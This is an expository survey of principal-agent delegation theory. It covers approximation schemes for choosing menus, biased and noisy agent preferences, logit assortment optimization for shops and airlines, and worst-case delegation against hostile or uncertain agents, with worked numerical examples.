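The weaker bound, from the lemma alone, still lets an algorithm's designer ignore some of the agent's worst outcomes, but far fewer. To overlook at most 1% of the principal's utility, the designer can ignore one outcome in 160,000, compared with one in 200 when biases are known.

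## Computing a nearly optimal menu

A polynomial-time approximation scheme is a family of algorithms, one for each level of accuracy. For example, one algorithm finds a menu that gives the principal at least 90% of the optimal utility, and another finds a menu that gives at least 99%. Each algorithm's running time grows as a fixed power of the number of actions, but the power is larger for the 99% guarantee. In December 2025, Bowers and colleagues presented such a scheme for delegated choice with known biases and independent values. The best earlier guarantee for this problem was one third of the optimal utility.

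### Why near-ties are the obstacle

Choosing a menu is hard because the utility an action adds for the principal depends on how often the agent prefers it to everything else on the menu, and therefore on the whole menu. If each action added a fixed amount, the principal could allow every action that added a positive amount.

The dependence is mild when the agent rarely has two attractive options at once. Suppose two actions each have a 1% chance of being attractive to the agent. Each is worth 10 to the principal when it is attractive and nothing otherwise. Adding their separate contributions gives 0.2, but the principal gets 0.199 on average because it can use only one when both are attractive. If each chance is 50%, the sum is 10 but the principal gets only 7.5.

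Near-ties can also lead the agent to an action that is worse for the principal. If the second action is worth only 0.1 to the principal and the agent slightly prefers it, the sum at 50% is 5.05, but the principal gets 2.55. An algorithm would have to track the agent's preferences in very fine detail to predict this.

Such coincidences make the exact problem NP-hard, because the optimal menu in the proof by Khodabakhsh and colleagues depends on how often two fallback actions are good at once. An algorithm that ignores coincidences will get such a case slightly wrong, but that is acceptable if the aim is to come within 1% of the optimum.

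### The procedure

The scheme divides the agent's utility into M ranges, or bins, numbered from lowest to highest. Under the optimal menu, the agent's utility from its pick should be equally likely to fall in each bin. The principal doesn't know the optimal menu, so it doesn't know where these bins lie, but it can try every possibility.

1. Guess M cut points t_1 < t_2 < ... < t_M, where bin j runs from t_{j−1} to t_j and the last cut point is the most the agent could get.
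2. For each action and each bin, compute how likely the action is to fall in the bin and how much it is worth to the principal when it does.
3. Find the menu with the highest estimated utility, adding up the contributions of its actions as if they never coincided, while keeping the probability of each bin close to its target.
4. Compute the true expected utility of the menu found for each guess, and return the best.

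The target for bin j is 1/j. Under the optimal menu, the agent's best option falls in bin j or lower with probability j/M and in bin j itself with probability 1/M. Therefore, if nothing on the menu falls above bin j, the chance that something falls in bin j is 1/j. With four bins, the targets are 1/4 for the top bin, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

Step 3 resembles the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Here each action uses up some of the permitted probability in every bin, so there are several limits. The standard method is dynamic programming, which considers the actions one at a time and, for each combination of amounts used so far, keeps only the menu with the highest estimate. It can discard the other menus with the same amounts used because any later action would affect them all in the same way.

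Rounding the amounts keeps the number of combinations manageable. With three limited bins and 100 possible amounts in each, there are a million combinations. Adding an action requires one more pass through these combinations, but doubles the number of possible menus. The rounding has to become finer as the number of actions grows, since small errors can add up.

Wrong guesses in step 1 add running time but do no other harm. Step 4 uses the true utility of each menu, which is easy to compute when values are independent, so overestimating a menu's utility gives it no advantage.

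### Why the result is close to optimal

The argument is short if we assume that the cut points can make the bins exactly equally likely and that the program doesn't need to round. Let p_ij be the probability that action i falls in bin j, given that it falls in bin j or lower. Let V_ij be the average value it contributes in bin j under the same condition:

V_ij = E[v_i · 1{i falls in bin j} | i falls in bin j or lower]

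Suppose the program considers only menus that don't exceed the targets, which means that for every bin j

Π_{i in A} (1 − p_ij) ≥ 1 − 1/j

The left-hand side is the probability that bin j is empty, given that nothing falls above it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the program can keep a running total. Among the menus that qualify, it picks the one that maximizes

Σ_j ((j − 1)/M) · Σ_{i in A} V_ij

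The weights make this estimate a safe one. For any qualifying menu, the probability that nothing falls above bin j is at least

(1 − 1/M)(1 − 1/(M − 1)) ... (1 − 1/(j + 1)) = j/M

Given this, the other actions all fall below bin j with probability at least 1 − 1/j. If action i also falls in bin j, the agent takes it. Action i therefore contributes at least (j/M)(1 − 1/j)V_ij in bin j, which is its term in the estimate. So any menu the program might choose gives the principal at least the estimated utility.

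Now consider the optimal menu A*, which qualifies when the guess is right. Let s_j be the share of its utility that comes from outcomes in bin j. In those outcomes, the value of the agent's pick is at most the sum of the values of all the actions in the bin, so s_j · f(A*) is at most (j/M) times the sum of the V_ij. The estimate for A* therefore counts at least a fraction 1 − 1/j of what bin j contributes. The program's menu A′ has at least as high an estimate, so

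f(A′) ≥ (1 − Σ_j s_j/j) · f(A*)

The possible loss is 1% of the hundredth bin's contribution, half of the second's, and all of the first's. Near-ties are rare in high bins because any action is unlikely to fall there, let alone two. They are common in low bins, where the estimate is of little use.

Without utility alignment, the argument would stop here, since the optimal menu might get most of its utility from the lowest bin. Under 2-alignment, the lowest j bins can supply at most a share 2j/M of the total. The loss is largest when the lower half of the bins supplies everything, at 2/M each. For an even number of bins, this gives

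f(A′) / f(A*) ≥ 1 − (2/M)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M/2))

The sum in brackets grows logarithmically in M, so the guarantee has the form 1 − O(log M / M), where O(·) omits a constant factor. Bowers and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for known biases and for pricing.

For problems where only the local-to-global lemma applies, including some with random biases, the proven guarantee is 1 − O(1/√M). The estimate ignores the lowest bin, which alone can hold a share of about 4/√M in these problems. With 10,000 bins, the calculation above bounds the loss at about 7%, compared with 0.2% under 2-alignment.

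### What the guarantee costs

A real program has to round, and the theorem that Bowers and colleagues prove for their algorithm allows for larger losses than the idealized calculation. The table compares the two for 2-aligned problems. Its last column comes from their bound on the running time, which is of order

m^(M+1) · n^(2M+1) · K^M · M^(4M)

for n actions with m settings each and at most K possible outcomes per setting. A menu has m = 2, since each action is either in or out.

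| Number of bins M | Ratio without rounding | Ratio proved for the algorithm | Power of n in the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.832 | 0.326 | 89 |
| 45 | 0.835 | 0.336 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.618 | 201 |

With no outside option, the best threshold menu guarantees one third of the optimal utility, and finding it requires comparing at most n menus. The scheme needs at least 45 bins for its proved ratio to exceed one third. With 45 bins and 30 actions that have two possible values each, its running-time bound is about 10^459 steps, even ignoring the constant factor. Thirty actions form only about a billion menus, so a firm choosing among 30 machines could have a computer try them all.

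Trying every menu eventually becomes slower, because the number of menus doubles with each added action. But with 45 bins and two possible values per action, the number of menus exceeds the bound only at about 2,080 actions, when both are above 10^600 and no computer could carry out either calculation.

These figures are proved bounds. The theorem guarantees the ratio even in the worst case, and a menu found with ten bins might be nearly optimal in an ordinary case. The running time is also an upper limit, and a program that ruled out most cut points early could be much faster. But a principal that wanted to use the scheme on a real problem would have to rely on experiments rather than the theorem.

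The result is mainly of theoretical value. Before it, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee 99% of the optimum. A much faster scheme may also be possible. The known hardness proof starts from integer partition, which computers can solve quickly when the numbers are small, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of both n and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss.

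### Shops and sellers

The scheme helps most when a shop's customers have a random outside option, a case that previously had no constant-factor guarantee. If tastes are independent, the scheme finds an assortment as close to the best one as the shop wants.

The algorithm needs only a small change to handle an outside option. As in the alignment proof for shops, we define the shop's utility from a good as its price times the chance that the customer can't do better elsewhere. The outside option then disappears from the problem, and we bin outcomes by the customer's favourite good in the shop. This method requires the outside option to be independent of the customer's tastes and worth nothing to the principal. The second condition is natural for a shop, which earns nothing from a sale elsewhere, but a firm might still benefit from whatever its operator does instead.

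In the earlier example with 100 wanted goods, the best threshold menu earns the shop about 0.02, while the scheme's proved ratio with 100 bins would guarantee it at least 0.39. The dynamic program can leave out the unwanted goods because it decides on each good separately.

Good algorithms for pricing already existed. Cai and Daskalakis's *Extreme-Value Theorems for Optimal Multidimensional Pricing* gives a fast method that comes within any chosen additive error of the best revenue when the buyer's values lie between 0 and 1. It also guarantees any chosen percentage of the best revenue if the values have a monotone hazard rate, a condition that rules out heavy tails. For the wider class of regular distributions, where lowering a price to make a sale more likely brings in less and less extra revenue, the method takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its running time is n raised to a power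 that slowly increases with n.

Bowers and colleagues guarantee any chosen percentage in polynomial time, for regular distributions and for any distributions with finitely many values. The dynamic program now picks one of m prices for each item instead of deciding whether to include it. A high price makes the item less attractive to the buyer, so the item uses less of the permitted probability in the high bins, but it brings in more revenue when it sells.

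Simpler pricing rules are still worth studying, for the same reason that budgets are. *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2026) analyses a rule that sets all prices using a single threshold on marginal revenue. With the right threshold, the rule secures a third of an upper bound on the revenue from any selling method, including methods that sell lotteries. Earlier work had guaranteed a quarter. This benchmark is more demanding than the one for the approximation scheme, which is the revenue from the best item prices.

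### Correlated values and lotteries

The scheme can't be extended to correlated values in general unless P = NP, because an approximation scheme would beat the constant factor in the hardness result of Khodabakhsh and colleagues. The scheme needs independence for utility alignment and for its estimate, which assumes that an action's value in a bin doesn't depend on where the other actions fall. When all the actions do well or badly together, the principal still has only the logarithmic guarantee for threshold menus.

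The scheme's benchmark is the best menu of plain actions, but a menu of lotteries can sometimes give the principal more. Drawing a menu of plain actions at random can't help a principal that knows the probabilities, because at least one menu in the draw is as good as the average. It can help a principal that doesn't know them and wants protection against the worst case. He and colleagues prove that, in their model with actions on a line, a suitable random draw of menus does as well as any randomized rule.

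Later work on the scheme appears scarce, and no published successor seems to have reduced its running time or improved its proved ratio. Other recent research on delegation concerns different models. For instance, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) studies a principal that can check the value of what the agent proposes.

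## Noisy agent preferences

A firm may know that its operator likes expensive machines without knowing how much the operator likes a particular brand. We can model this by making each bias b_i random and assuming the principal knows its distribution but not its value. As before, the agent sees v_i + b_i for every action and takes the action with the highest total.

The randomness can represent unpredictable taste, in which case the total is the agent's true utility. It can also represent measurement error, in which case the agent wants exactly what the principal wants but has only an estimate of each value and takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, so the same analysis applies to both. Until the end of this section, each bias is independent of all the values and of the other biases.

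### What noise costs the principal

Suppose there are 10 actions whose values follow a standard normal distribution, and the biases are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (Values can be negative here, so think of them as measured from an average action.) The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54. The totals have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the highest total averages 1.54 · √(1 + σ²). Only part of this is value to the principal, because an action with a high total usually owes some of it to luck in the bias:

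E[v_i | v_i + b_i = u] = u / (1 + σ²)

The agent's pick is therefore worth 1.54/√(1 + σ²) to the principal on average.

| Noise σ | Average total of the agent's pick | Average value to the principal | Share of the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 71% |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 | 32% |

If the noise is measurement error, an agent with σ = 3 that takes its estimates at face value expects 4.87 and gets 0.49. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

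The ten actions are alike, so the principal does best to allow all of them, and no menu gives more than the table shows. Adding more actions of the same kind raises the principal's utility very slowly. With σ = 3, the principal would need about a million actions to get back to 1.54.

### When to exclude a noisy action

If some actions are noisier than others, the principal may do better to forbid the noisiest. Suppose nine of the ten actions have no bias and the tenth has a bias with standard deviation 10. Without the tenth action, the agent always takes the best of the nine, which is worth 1.49 to the principal on average. If the principal also allows the tenth, the agent takes it 44% of the time, and it is then worth only 0.09 on average. The principal's expected utility falls to 0.88.

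The tenth action is as good as the others on average, but its appeal to the agent varies so much that the agent often picks it over nine good alternatives for reasons almost unrelated to its value.

A few such actions can make a large menu much less valuable. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies someone who must pick one of n boxes using an estimate of each box's reward, with normally distributed errors of known variance. In one example with n = 1,000, each box contains a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and is otherwise empty. The estimates for about 40 boxes have enormous errors, and the rest are exact. Picking the box with the highest estimate yields at most 4 on average, while doing so after excluding the noisy boxes yields more than 600.

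Their remedy is in effect a random menu. It ranks the boxes by noise, draws a fraction α between 0 and 1, and takes the highest estimate among the least noisy fraction α of the boxes. If a share c of the boxes is accurate enough, this secures at least c²/20 of the average best reward. The fraction is random because they assume nobody knows the distribution of rewards, and so nobody knows how much noise is too much. A principal that knows the distributions can compare all the cutoffs and use the best one, which does at least as well as a random one.

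A gentler approach keeps every option but subtracts a penalty from noisy estimates. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (Mahdian, Mao and Wang, 2022) assumes that an adversary chooses the values. Under this assumption, choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to arbitrarily more regret than the best rule, even with two options. The paper gives a rule whose regret is always within a constant factor of the best. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe this rule as subtracting from each estimate a penalty that depends on its noise distribution. A principal that can only allow or forbid actions is limited to penalties of zero (allow) or infinity (forbid).

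Whether exclusion is necessary depends on what the noise represents. If the noise is measurement error, an agent that understands this would shrink the tenth estimate by a factor of 101 before comparing it with the others. It would then rarely choose the tenth action by mistake, and the principal could safely allow all ten. But if the noise reflects the agent's tastes, the agent has no reason to discount it.

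### Why a nearly optimal menu is still computable

When biases are known, the principal can order the actions from least to most biased and apply a cutoff. Random biases differ in both average and spread, so they have no obvious order. The approximation scheme doesn't need one because it decides on each action separately, but it requires that the agent's worst outcomes supply only a limited share of the principal's utility.

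The proof of this for known biases no longer works, because a random bias can make a worthless action attractive to the agent. Bowers and colleagues instead use their local-to-global lemma, which requires only that each action be aligned by itself. They show that independent noise satisfies this with f = 1:

E[v_i | v_i + b_i ≤ U] ≤ E[v_i]

To prove it, suppose first that we know the bias is b. The condition v_i + b_i ≤ U then says that v_i is at most U − b. Learning that a random number lies below some limit can never raise its average, so

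E[v_i | v_i ≤ U − b] ≤ E[v_i]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on b, because the value and the bias are independent. The left-hand side of the original inequality is a weighted average of such terms over the possible biases, so it can't exceed E[v_i] either.

Learning that an action has low appeal to the agent never raises its expected value. When the noise is very large, this information barely changes the expected value, so the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal.

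With the lemma, the scheme can again come as close to the optimal menu as the principal likes, though it needs many more bins than with known biases. This guarantee is relative to the optimal menu under noise, not the first-best. In the example with σ = 3, even 99% of that optimum is less than a third of the first-best.

### Adding a random outside option

Suppose the agent also has an outside option that is worth nothing to the principal. Its utility to the agent is random and independent of everything else. Let G(x) again be the probability that this utility is at most x.

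As for shops, we can remove the outside option from the problem by multiplying the principal's utility from each action by the chance that the action beats it. The principal's utility from action i becomes

v_i · G(v_i + b_i)

To apply the local-to-global lemma, we need each action to be aligned by itself under the new utilities:

E[v_i · G(v_i + b_i) | v_i + b_i ≤ U] ≤ E[v_i · G(v_i + b_i)]

This inequality is true, but the proof in the June 2025 preprint by Bowers and colleagues has a gap because it assumes that an action's average value, given its total, rises with the total. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove this for normal noise, but it isn't true in general. For example, if v_i is 0 or 1 and b_i is 0 or 10, an action with a total of 1 has value 1, but an action with a total of 10 has value 0.

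We can repair the proof by conditioning on the bias first, as before, although there is now a second step.

1. Fix the bias at b. Since v_i is never negative and G never decreases, v_i · G(v_i + b) can only go up as v_i does. Learning that v_i is at most U − b therefore can't raise its average above H(b) = E[v_i · G(v_i + b)], the average for that bias without the condition.
2. Now let the bias vary. Totals of at most U are more likely when the bias is low, so learning that the total is at most U shifts probability towards low biases. H(b) can only go up with b, because a more appealing action beats the outside option at least as often. The shift therefore can't raise the average of H(b), which without the condition is E[v_i · G(v_i + b_i)].

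The second step was unnecessary without an outside option because the average value was then the same for every bias.

In the example, let each value and each bias be equally likely, and let the outside option give the agent 0.5 or 5 with equal chance. The possible totals are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the principal's new utilities are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. The utility falls from 0.5 to 0 as the total rises from 1 to 10, so the assumption in the original proof fails. But the principal's average utility is 0.25 over the agent's worst half of outcomes and 0.17 over its worst three quarters, both below the overall average of 0.375.

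### Logit choice

A shop with fixed prices is an extreme case of noisy preferences. The shop knows exactly what each sale is worth to it and is uncertain only about which item the customer will like. For one kind of noise, the shop can find the exact optimal menu with almost no computation.

In the multinomial logit model, the customer's utility from item i is a known average u_i plus noise. The noise is independent across items and follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The outside option has an average utility of 0 and noise of the same kind. If the shop offers a set S, the customer buys item i with probability

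w_i / (1 + Σ_{j in S} w_j), where w_i = e^(u_i)

and the 1 is the weight of the outside option. This formula holds because choosing the highest utility under Gumbel noise is mathematically the same as waiting for the first of several independent alarms, where alarm i goes off at a random time at rate w_i. The chance that a given alarm goes off first is its share of the total rate.

If item i brings in revenue r_i, the average revenue per customer is

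R(S) = Σ_{i in S} w_i r_i / (1 + Σ_{i in S} w_i)

*Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 2001 working paper, published 2004) proves that a revenue-ordered assortment is optimal here. The proof shows that mixing two such assortments can match any other assortment's chance of a sale while earning at least as much.

There is also a shorter proof. Let R* be the highest average revenue of any assortment. Every S satisfies R(S) ≤ R*, and multiplying out the fraction turns this into

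Σ_{i in S} w_i (r_i − R*) ≤ R*

The two sides are equal exactly when S is optimal, so an optimal assortment makes the left-hand side as large as possible. Each item in S adds w_i(r_i − R*) to that side, regardless of which other items are offered. An optimal assortment therefore includes every item whose revenue exceeds R* and excludes every item whose revenue is below R*. Items whose revenue is exactly R* can be included or left out.

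Take three items with revenues of 10, 6 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Items offered (by revenue) | Average revenue per customer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5/1.5 = 3.33 |
| 10, 6 | 11/2.5 = 4.40 |
| 10, 6, 3 | 17/4.5 = 3.78 |
| 10, 3 | 11/3.5 = 3.14 |
| 6 | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| 6, 3 | 12/4 = 3.00 |
| 3 | 6/3 = 2.00 |

The best assortment is the first two items. It is worth 4.40, which is between the second item's revenue of 6 and the third's revenue of 3.

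The shop doesn't need to know R* in advance. It can add items from the most expensive down and stop when the next item's revenue is below the current average. Adding an item to a logit menu draws the same fraction of customers away from every other option, including leaving without buying. The third item would attract 4/9 of all customers, who currently bring in 4.40 on average, and would earn 3 from each. Its popularity affects how much the shop would lose by adding it, but not whether the shop should add it.

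Talluri and van Ryzin developed the rule for airlines, where each sale uses up a seat that the airline might sell later. The airline subtracts the expected value of the seat from each fare and applies the same rule. If a seat in the example is worth 5, the net revenues are 5, 1 and −2. Offering only the first fare gives 1.67 per customer, while offering the first two gives 1.40. The airline should withhold the second fare, even though it exceeds the value of the seat, because some of its buyers would otherwise pay the higher fare.

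In simulations of flights with 185 seats and ten fares, a booking system based on this idea earned 68,373 per flight when customers weren't very sensitive to price, compared with 61,049 for a standard airline heuristic. When customers were more sensitive, the two systems earned nearly the same, 36,507 and 36,414. The simulated customers followed the logit model, so these figures measure the system's benefit only when that model is right.

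Small departures from the model can make a single cutoff suboptimal. *Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model* (2017) considers customers who look at the goods in two stages. In one example, the best assortment is a single good that earns 9.09. Any cutoff low enough to include this good also admits a more expensive one, and the best cutoff earns 8.12, or 89% of the optimum. A version of the rule that treats the two stages separately is optimal.

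### Noise that depends on the value

If an action's bias is correlated with its value, the action may no longer be aligned by itself. Suppose an action is worth 100 to the principal 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, and its bias is −200 when it is valuable and 0 when it isn't. All of the action's value then comes from the agent's worst 1% of outcomes. An algorithm that ignored those outcomes would choose an action that is always worth 0.5 over this one, even though this one is worth 1 on average.

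Only some kinds of correlation cause this problem. If an agent exaggerates good actions, its bias rises with the value, but it is still more attracted to better actions, so the inequality holds. Even a negative correlation can be harmless. An agent that correctly discounts its noisy estimates will underrate the best actions and overrate the worst, which makes its bias negatively correlated with the value. But a low estimate still means a low value on average.

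### Noise that is correlated across actions

Correlation between the biases of different actions can help the principal. If the agent has no outside option, noise that affects every action equally doesn't change its choice. In the example with ten normal actions and σ = 3, suppose any two biases have a correlation of 0.9. Only a tenth of the bias variance then affects how the agent ranks the actions, so the principal gets 1.54/√1.9, or 1.12, instead of 0.49.

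The methods for finding a good menu are less robust. The approximation scheme requires independence. The logit rule fails when a shop can't tell its different types of customer apart, because a customer who likes one item is then more likely to like certain others.

Talluri and van Ryzin give an example with three fares that earn 400, 100 and 50, net of the seat's value. Half the customers can use only the first two fares and buy the cheaper one if the airline offers both. The other half can afford only the third. The airline earns the most, 225 on average, by offering the first and third fares. A cutoff that admits the third fare must also admit the second, which all the first fare's customers would then buy, so the average falls to 75. The best cutoff admits only the first fare and earns 200.

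That is still 89% of the optimum. For these three fares, Berbeglia and Joret's price bound guarantees at least 44%, no matter how customers' tastes are correlated.

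## Adversarial preferences when the principal cannot check the choice

Random noise hurts the principal only by chance, and a principal that knows the distribution of the noise can plan for the average harm. But a firm with a new operator may not know which brands the operator likes, and may have no records from which to estimate the odds. The firm can then judge a menu by how much it gives the firm under the worst preferences the agent might have. In what follows, the principal still knows how the values are distributed.

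### A hostile agent

The worst possible agent wants the principal to do badly, so its utility from action i is −v_i. It always takes the least valuable action on the menu, and menu A gives the principal

E[min_{i in A} v_i]

The least valuable action on the menu is never better for the principal than any other action k, so its expected value is at most E[v_k]. The principal does at least as well by allowing only k. The best menu is therefore the single action with the highest mean value, and the principal gains nothing by delegating. Lotteries don't help, because the agent would pick whichever lottery was worst for the principal.

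In the first example, A is worth 10 or 0 with equal chance and B is always worth 5. A hostile agent facing {A, B} takes A when it is worth 0 and B when A is worth 10. The principal gets 2.5 on average, half of what either action gives alone. Checking proposals would make a large difference here. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (2026) proves a one-half guarantee for a principal that can check them, whatever positive utilities the agent has.

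To be this harmful, an agent needs biases that change with the values (here b_i = −2v_i). Fixed biases do less damage, even if they are unknown and arbitrarily large. Let g be the agent's pick from menu A, and let p_i be the probability that it picks action i. The agent takes its favourite every time, so it does at least as well on average as it would by ignoring the values and drawing action i with probability p_i:

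E[v_g + b_g] ≥ Σ_i p_i (E[v_i] + b_i)

The average bias of the pick is Σ_i p_i b_i, which appears on both sides and cancels. This leaves

E[v_g] ≥ Σ_i p_i E[v_i]

The principal therefore gets at least the lowest mean on the menu, and exactly that if the agent has a huge bias toward the action with that mean. No menu guarantees more than the single action with the highest mean, but a menu with more than one action can guarantee as much. A and B both have a mean of 5, so {A, B} never gives less than 5 against fixed biases, and it may give 7.5.

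Suppose instead that the agent is hostile with probability h and otherwise shares the principal's preferences. The menu {A, B} then gives 7.5(1 − h) + 2.5h, which is more than 5 if h is below one half. The cutoff is one half for any two actions with equal means whose values sometimes differ. The higher and lower of two values always add up to the sum of both, so an aligned agent gains as much as a hostile one loses.

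### Biases within known limits

A principal usually knows something about the agent's preferences. Suppose each bias b_i lies somewhere between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit h_i, and let W be the distance from the lowest l_i on the menu to the highest h_i. If the agent takes g when it could have taken i, then v_g + b_g is at least v_i + b_i, so

v_g ≥ v_i − (b_g − b_i) ≥ v_i − W

This is true of the best action on the menu as well, so

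E[v_g] ≥ E[max_{i in A} v_i] − W

The inequality holds in every state, so it does not require independence, and the biases can vary with the state as long as they stay within their limits. For example, suppose a firm's approved machines cost between 10 and 14, and the operator's taste for a brand adds or subtracts at most 1. The biases then lie between 9 and 15, so the machine the operator picks is worth at most 6 less to the firm than the best one on the list.

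The bound can't be improved without further information. Suppose one action is always worth 10 and another is always worth 6. If the second action's bias might exceed the first's by slightly more than 4, the agent may choose the second.

A larger menu raises the average value of the best action but may also raise W. A cap on bias handles part of this trade-off automatically. Suppose the principal allows every action whose upper limit is at most t. The agent's pick then has a bias of at most t, so by the same reasoning its value is at most t − s below that of any allowed action whose lower limit is at least s. Allowed actions with much lower biases don't weaken this guarantee, because the agent picks one only if its value makes up for its low bias. The principal can compute the guarantee for each pair of s and t taken from the limits, and use the t that gives the best one.

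He and colleagues find a similar result for actions on a line when the distribution of states is unknown. If the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, the rule that minimizes worst-case regret for a bias equal to that limit is still optimal.

### When a small error changes the choice

The bound based on W can be far below the utility the principal gets. In the first example, the biases of A and B are 0 and 4, so W is 4 even when the principal knows both exactly. The bound guarantees only 3.5 from {A, B}, but this menu gives 7.5. The bound is lower because it allows for a loss from any difference in bias, even one that never changes the agent's choice.

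The agent gets 10 from a good A and 9 from B. If each bias can be off by up to e, A's advantage can shrink by 2e, so the agent may prefer B even to a good A once e exceeds 0.5. The agent may then take B every time, and the principal gets 5. When A is worthless, the agent prefers B by 9, so only an error above 4.5 can reverse that preference.

| Largest error in each bias | Guarantee from {A, B} if errors are fixed | Guarantee if errors can vary with the state |
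|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Above 0.5, up to 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Above 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The drop at 0.5 removes the whole benefit of delegation.

Much smaller errors can have the same effect on a menu that relies on near-ties. In the five-action example that shows why threshold menus can't guarantee more than a third, the optimal menu {1, 3, 5} gives 0.272 when ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. If each bias can be off by slightly more than 0.001, the agent may prefer action 5 even when it is worthless. The menu then gives 0.1, the lowest mean of its three actions.

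A principal with only estimates of the biases can test a menu for this weakness. In each state, it finds the actions whose estimated utility to the agent is within 2e of the highest, and assumes the agent picks the one that is worst for the principal. The principal's average utility over all states under this assumption is a guarantee, and it is never lower than the bound based on W.

### Many decisions by the same agent

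A principal can do better when the agent makes many similar decisions. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) considers cases such as a teacher grading a whole class. The school knows how performance is distributed but not how each student did or whether the teacher is harsh, lenient or fond of extreme grades. It assumes only that the teacher, like the school, values a given grade increase at least as much for a better student as for a worse one.

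The school can fix in advance how many students get each grade and let the teacher decide who gets which. If the worse of two students has the higher grade, swapping their grades can't make the teacher worse off. So every possible teacher is willing to rank the students honestly, which is what the school wants. This is still a menu, but each item is a complete list of grades for the class.

The harder part is to show that no more flexible rule has a better worst case. Frankel assumes that the possible preferences include some extreme ones, such as those of a teacher who cares far more about raising the average grade than about which student gets which grade. Given any freedom over the mix of grades, such a teacher would choose the same mix however well the students did. So in the worst case, the school learns nothing from leaving the mix open, and it does at least as well by choosing the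 mix itself.

Suppose there are N decisions, each with a state θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal loses (a − θ)² on each. Without delegation, the principal sets every action to one half and loses an average of 1/12 per decision. Under the best ranking rule, the agent ranks the states and the jth lowest gets the action j/(N + 1). The average loss per decision falls to 1/(6(N + 1)), which closes (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the gap to the first-best, or 82% with 10 decisions.

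The principal can allow more freedom if it knows more about the agent. Suppose the agent loses (a − θ − b)² on each decision, with the same unknown b every time. Expanding the square shows that b affects the agent's ranking of actions only through the term 2ba. Across all decisions, these terms add up to 2b times the sum of the actions. If the principal fixes that sum, the bias can't affect the agent's choices, and the agent otherwise wants what the principal wants. A school that requires a class average of 3.0 is setting this kind of budget. But the budget would work badly with a teacher who likes to give everyone a B, because all Bs average 3.0. Requiring a fixed number of each grade prevents this.

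When the agent has to settle each decision before seeing the next, it can't rank all the states. The principal can instead issue a quota, a list of actions that the agent must use once each. The agent will use a quota honestly only under a stronger assumption, because it has to compare today's state with uncertain future ones, and two parties who rank known states alike may disagree about that comparison. Frankel proves that quotas are max-min optimal if both parties have quadratic losses measured in terms of the state and the agent's possible preferences are varied enough.

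The table shows how much of the gain from full information each rule secures with uniform states.

| Rule | Two decisions | Three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with all states seen first | 33% | 50% |
| Budget, with all states seen first | 50% | 67% |
| Quota, one decision at a time | 18.75% | 30.5% |
| Budget, one decision at a time | 25% | 38.9% |

The guarantee for rankings depends on the two parties agreeing about order. A hostile teacher would give the best grades to the worst students. With two decisions, the principal would then lose 1/6 per decision, twice its loss without delegating. The principal also needs to know how the states are distributed to choose a good list. *Prior-Free Delegation* finds that, under a symmetry condition, linking the decisions doesn't improve the worst case when the principal doesn't know the states' joint distribution.

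### Knowing only the agent's favourite action

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, study a principal that knows which action the agent would like best in each state but not how it ranks the others. That ranking matters when the menu excludes the agent's favourite. They assume that the agent's utility falls along any straight line away from its favourite, and that the principal's preferences are similarly well behaved. They prove that a convex menu is then max-min optimal. A convex menu contains every point on the line between any two of its actions, so when actions are numbers it is an interval.

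Gaps in the menu are harmful when the principal can't tell which end of a gap the agent will choose. Suppose the menu contains only 0.2 and 0.8, the agent's favourite is 0.5, and the principal would like 0.4. If the agent picks 0.8, the squared error is 0.16. If the principal fills the gap, the agent takes 0.5 and the squared error is 0.01. In general, the agent's favourite lies between the two ends of the gap, so it is at least as good for the principal as the worse end. When the principal knows the agent's preferences fully, by contrast, the best menu can have gaps.

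Uncertainty can give the agent either more freedom or less. Alonso and colleagues illustrate this with states that are points in a disk of radius 1. The agent wants the action to equal the state θ, and the principal wants it to equal λθ, which is closer to the centre. Suppose the principal allows a smaller disk of radius r, and the state lies outside it at a distance d from the centre. If the agent simply takes the nearest allowed point, the disk keeps it fairly close to what the principal wants. But an agent with unknown preferences may slide along the edge, as far as the point where a straight line from θ just touches the disk. For a principal with squared losses, the loss there is

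λ²d² + r²(1 − 2λ)

Fixing the action at the centre gives a loss of λ²d². If λ is above one half, the loss therefore falls as r grows, and the principal does best to allow every action. If λ is below one half, the principal does best to allow only the centre.

If the principal knew that the agent would take the nearest allowed point, it would give the agent partial freedom. For example, if the distance d is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best radius is 0.43 when λ is 0.6 and 0.25 when λ is 0.4. When the principal is uncertain about the agent, it would instead give full freedom in the first case and none in the second.

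If an action has several dimensions and the parties disagree about only a few, restricting those few may also do harm by leading the agent to distort the others. Alonso and colleagues prove that when the parties agree on enough dimensions, the principal should leave every dimension unrestricted, including those on which they disagree.

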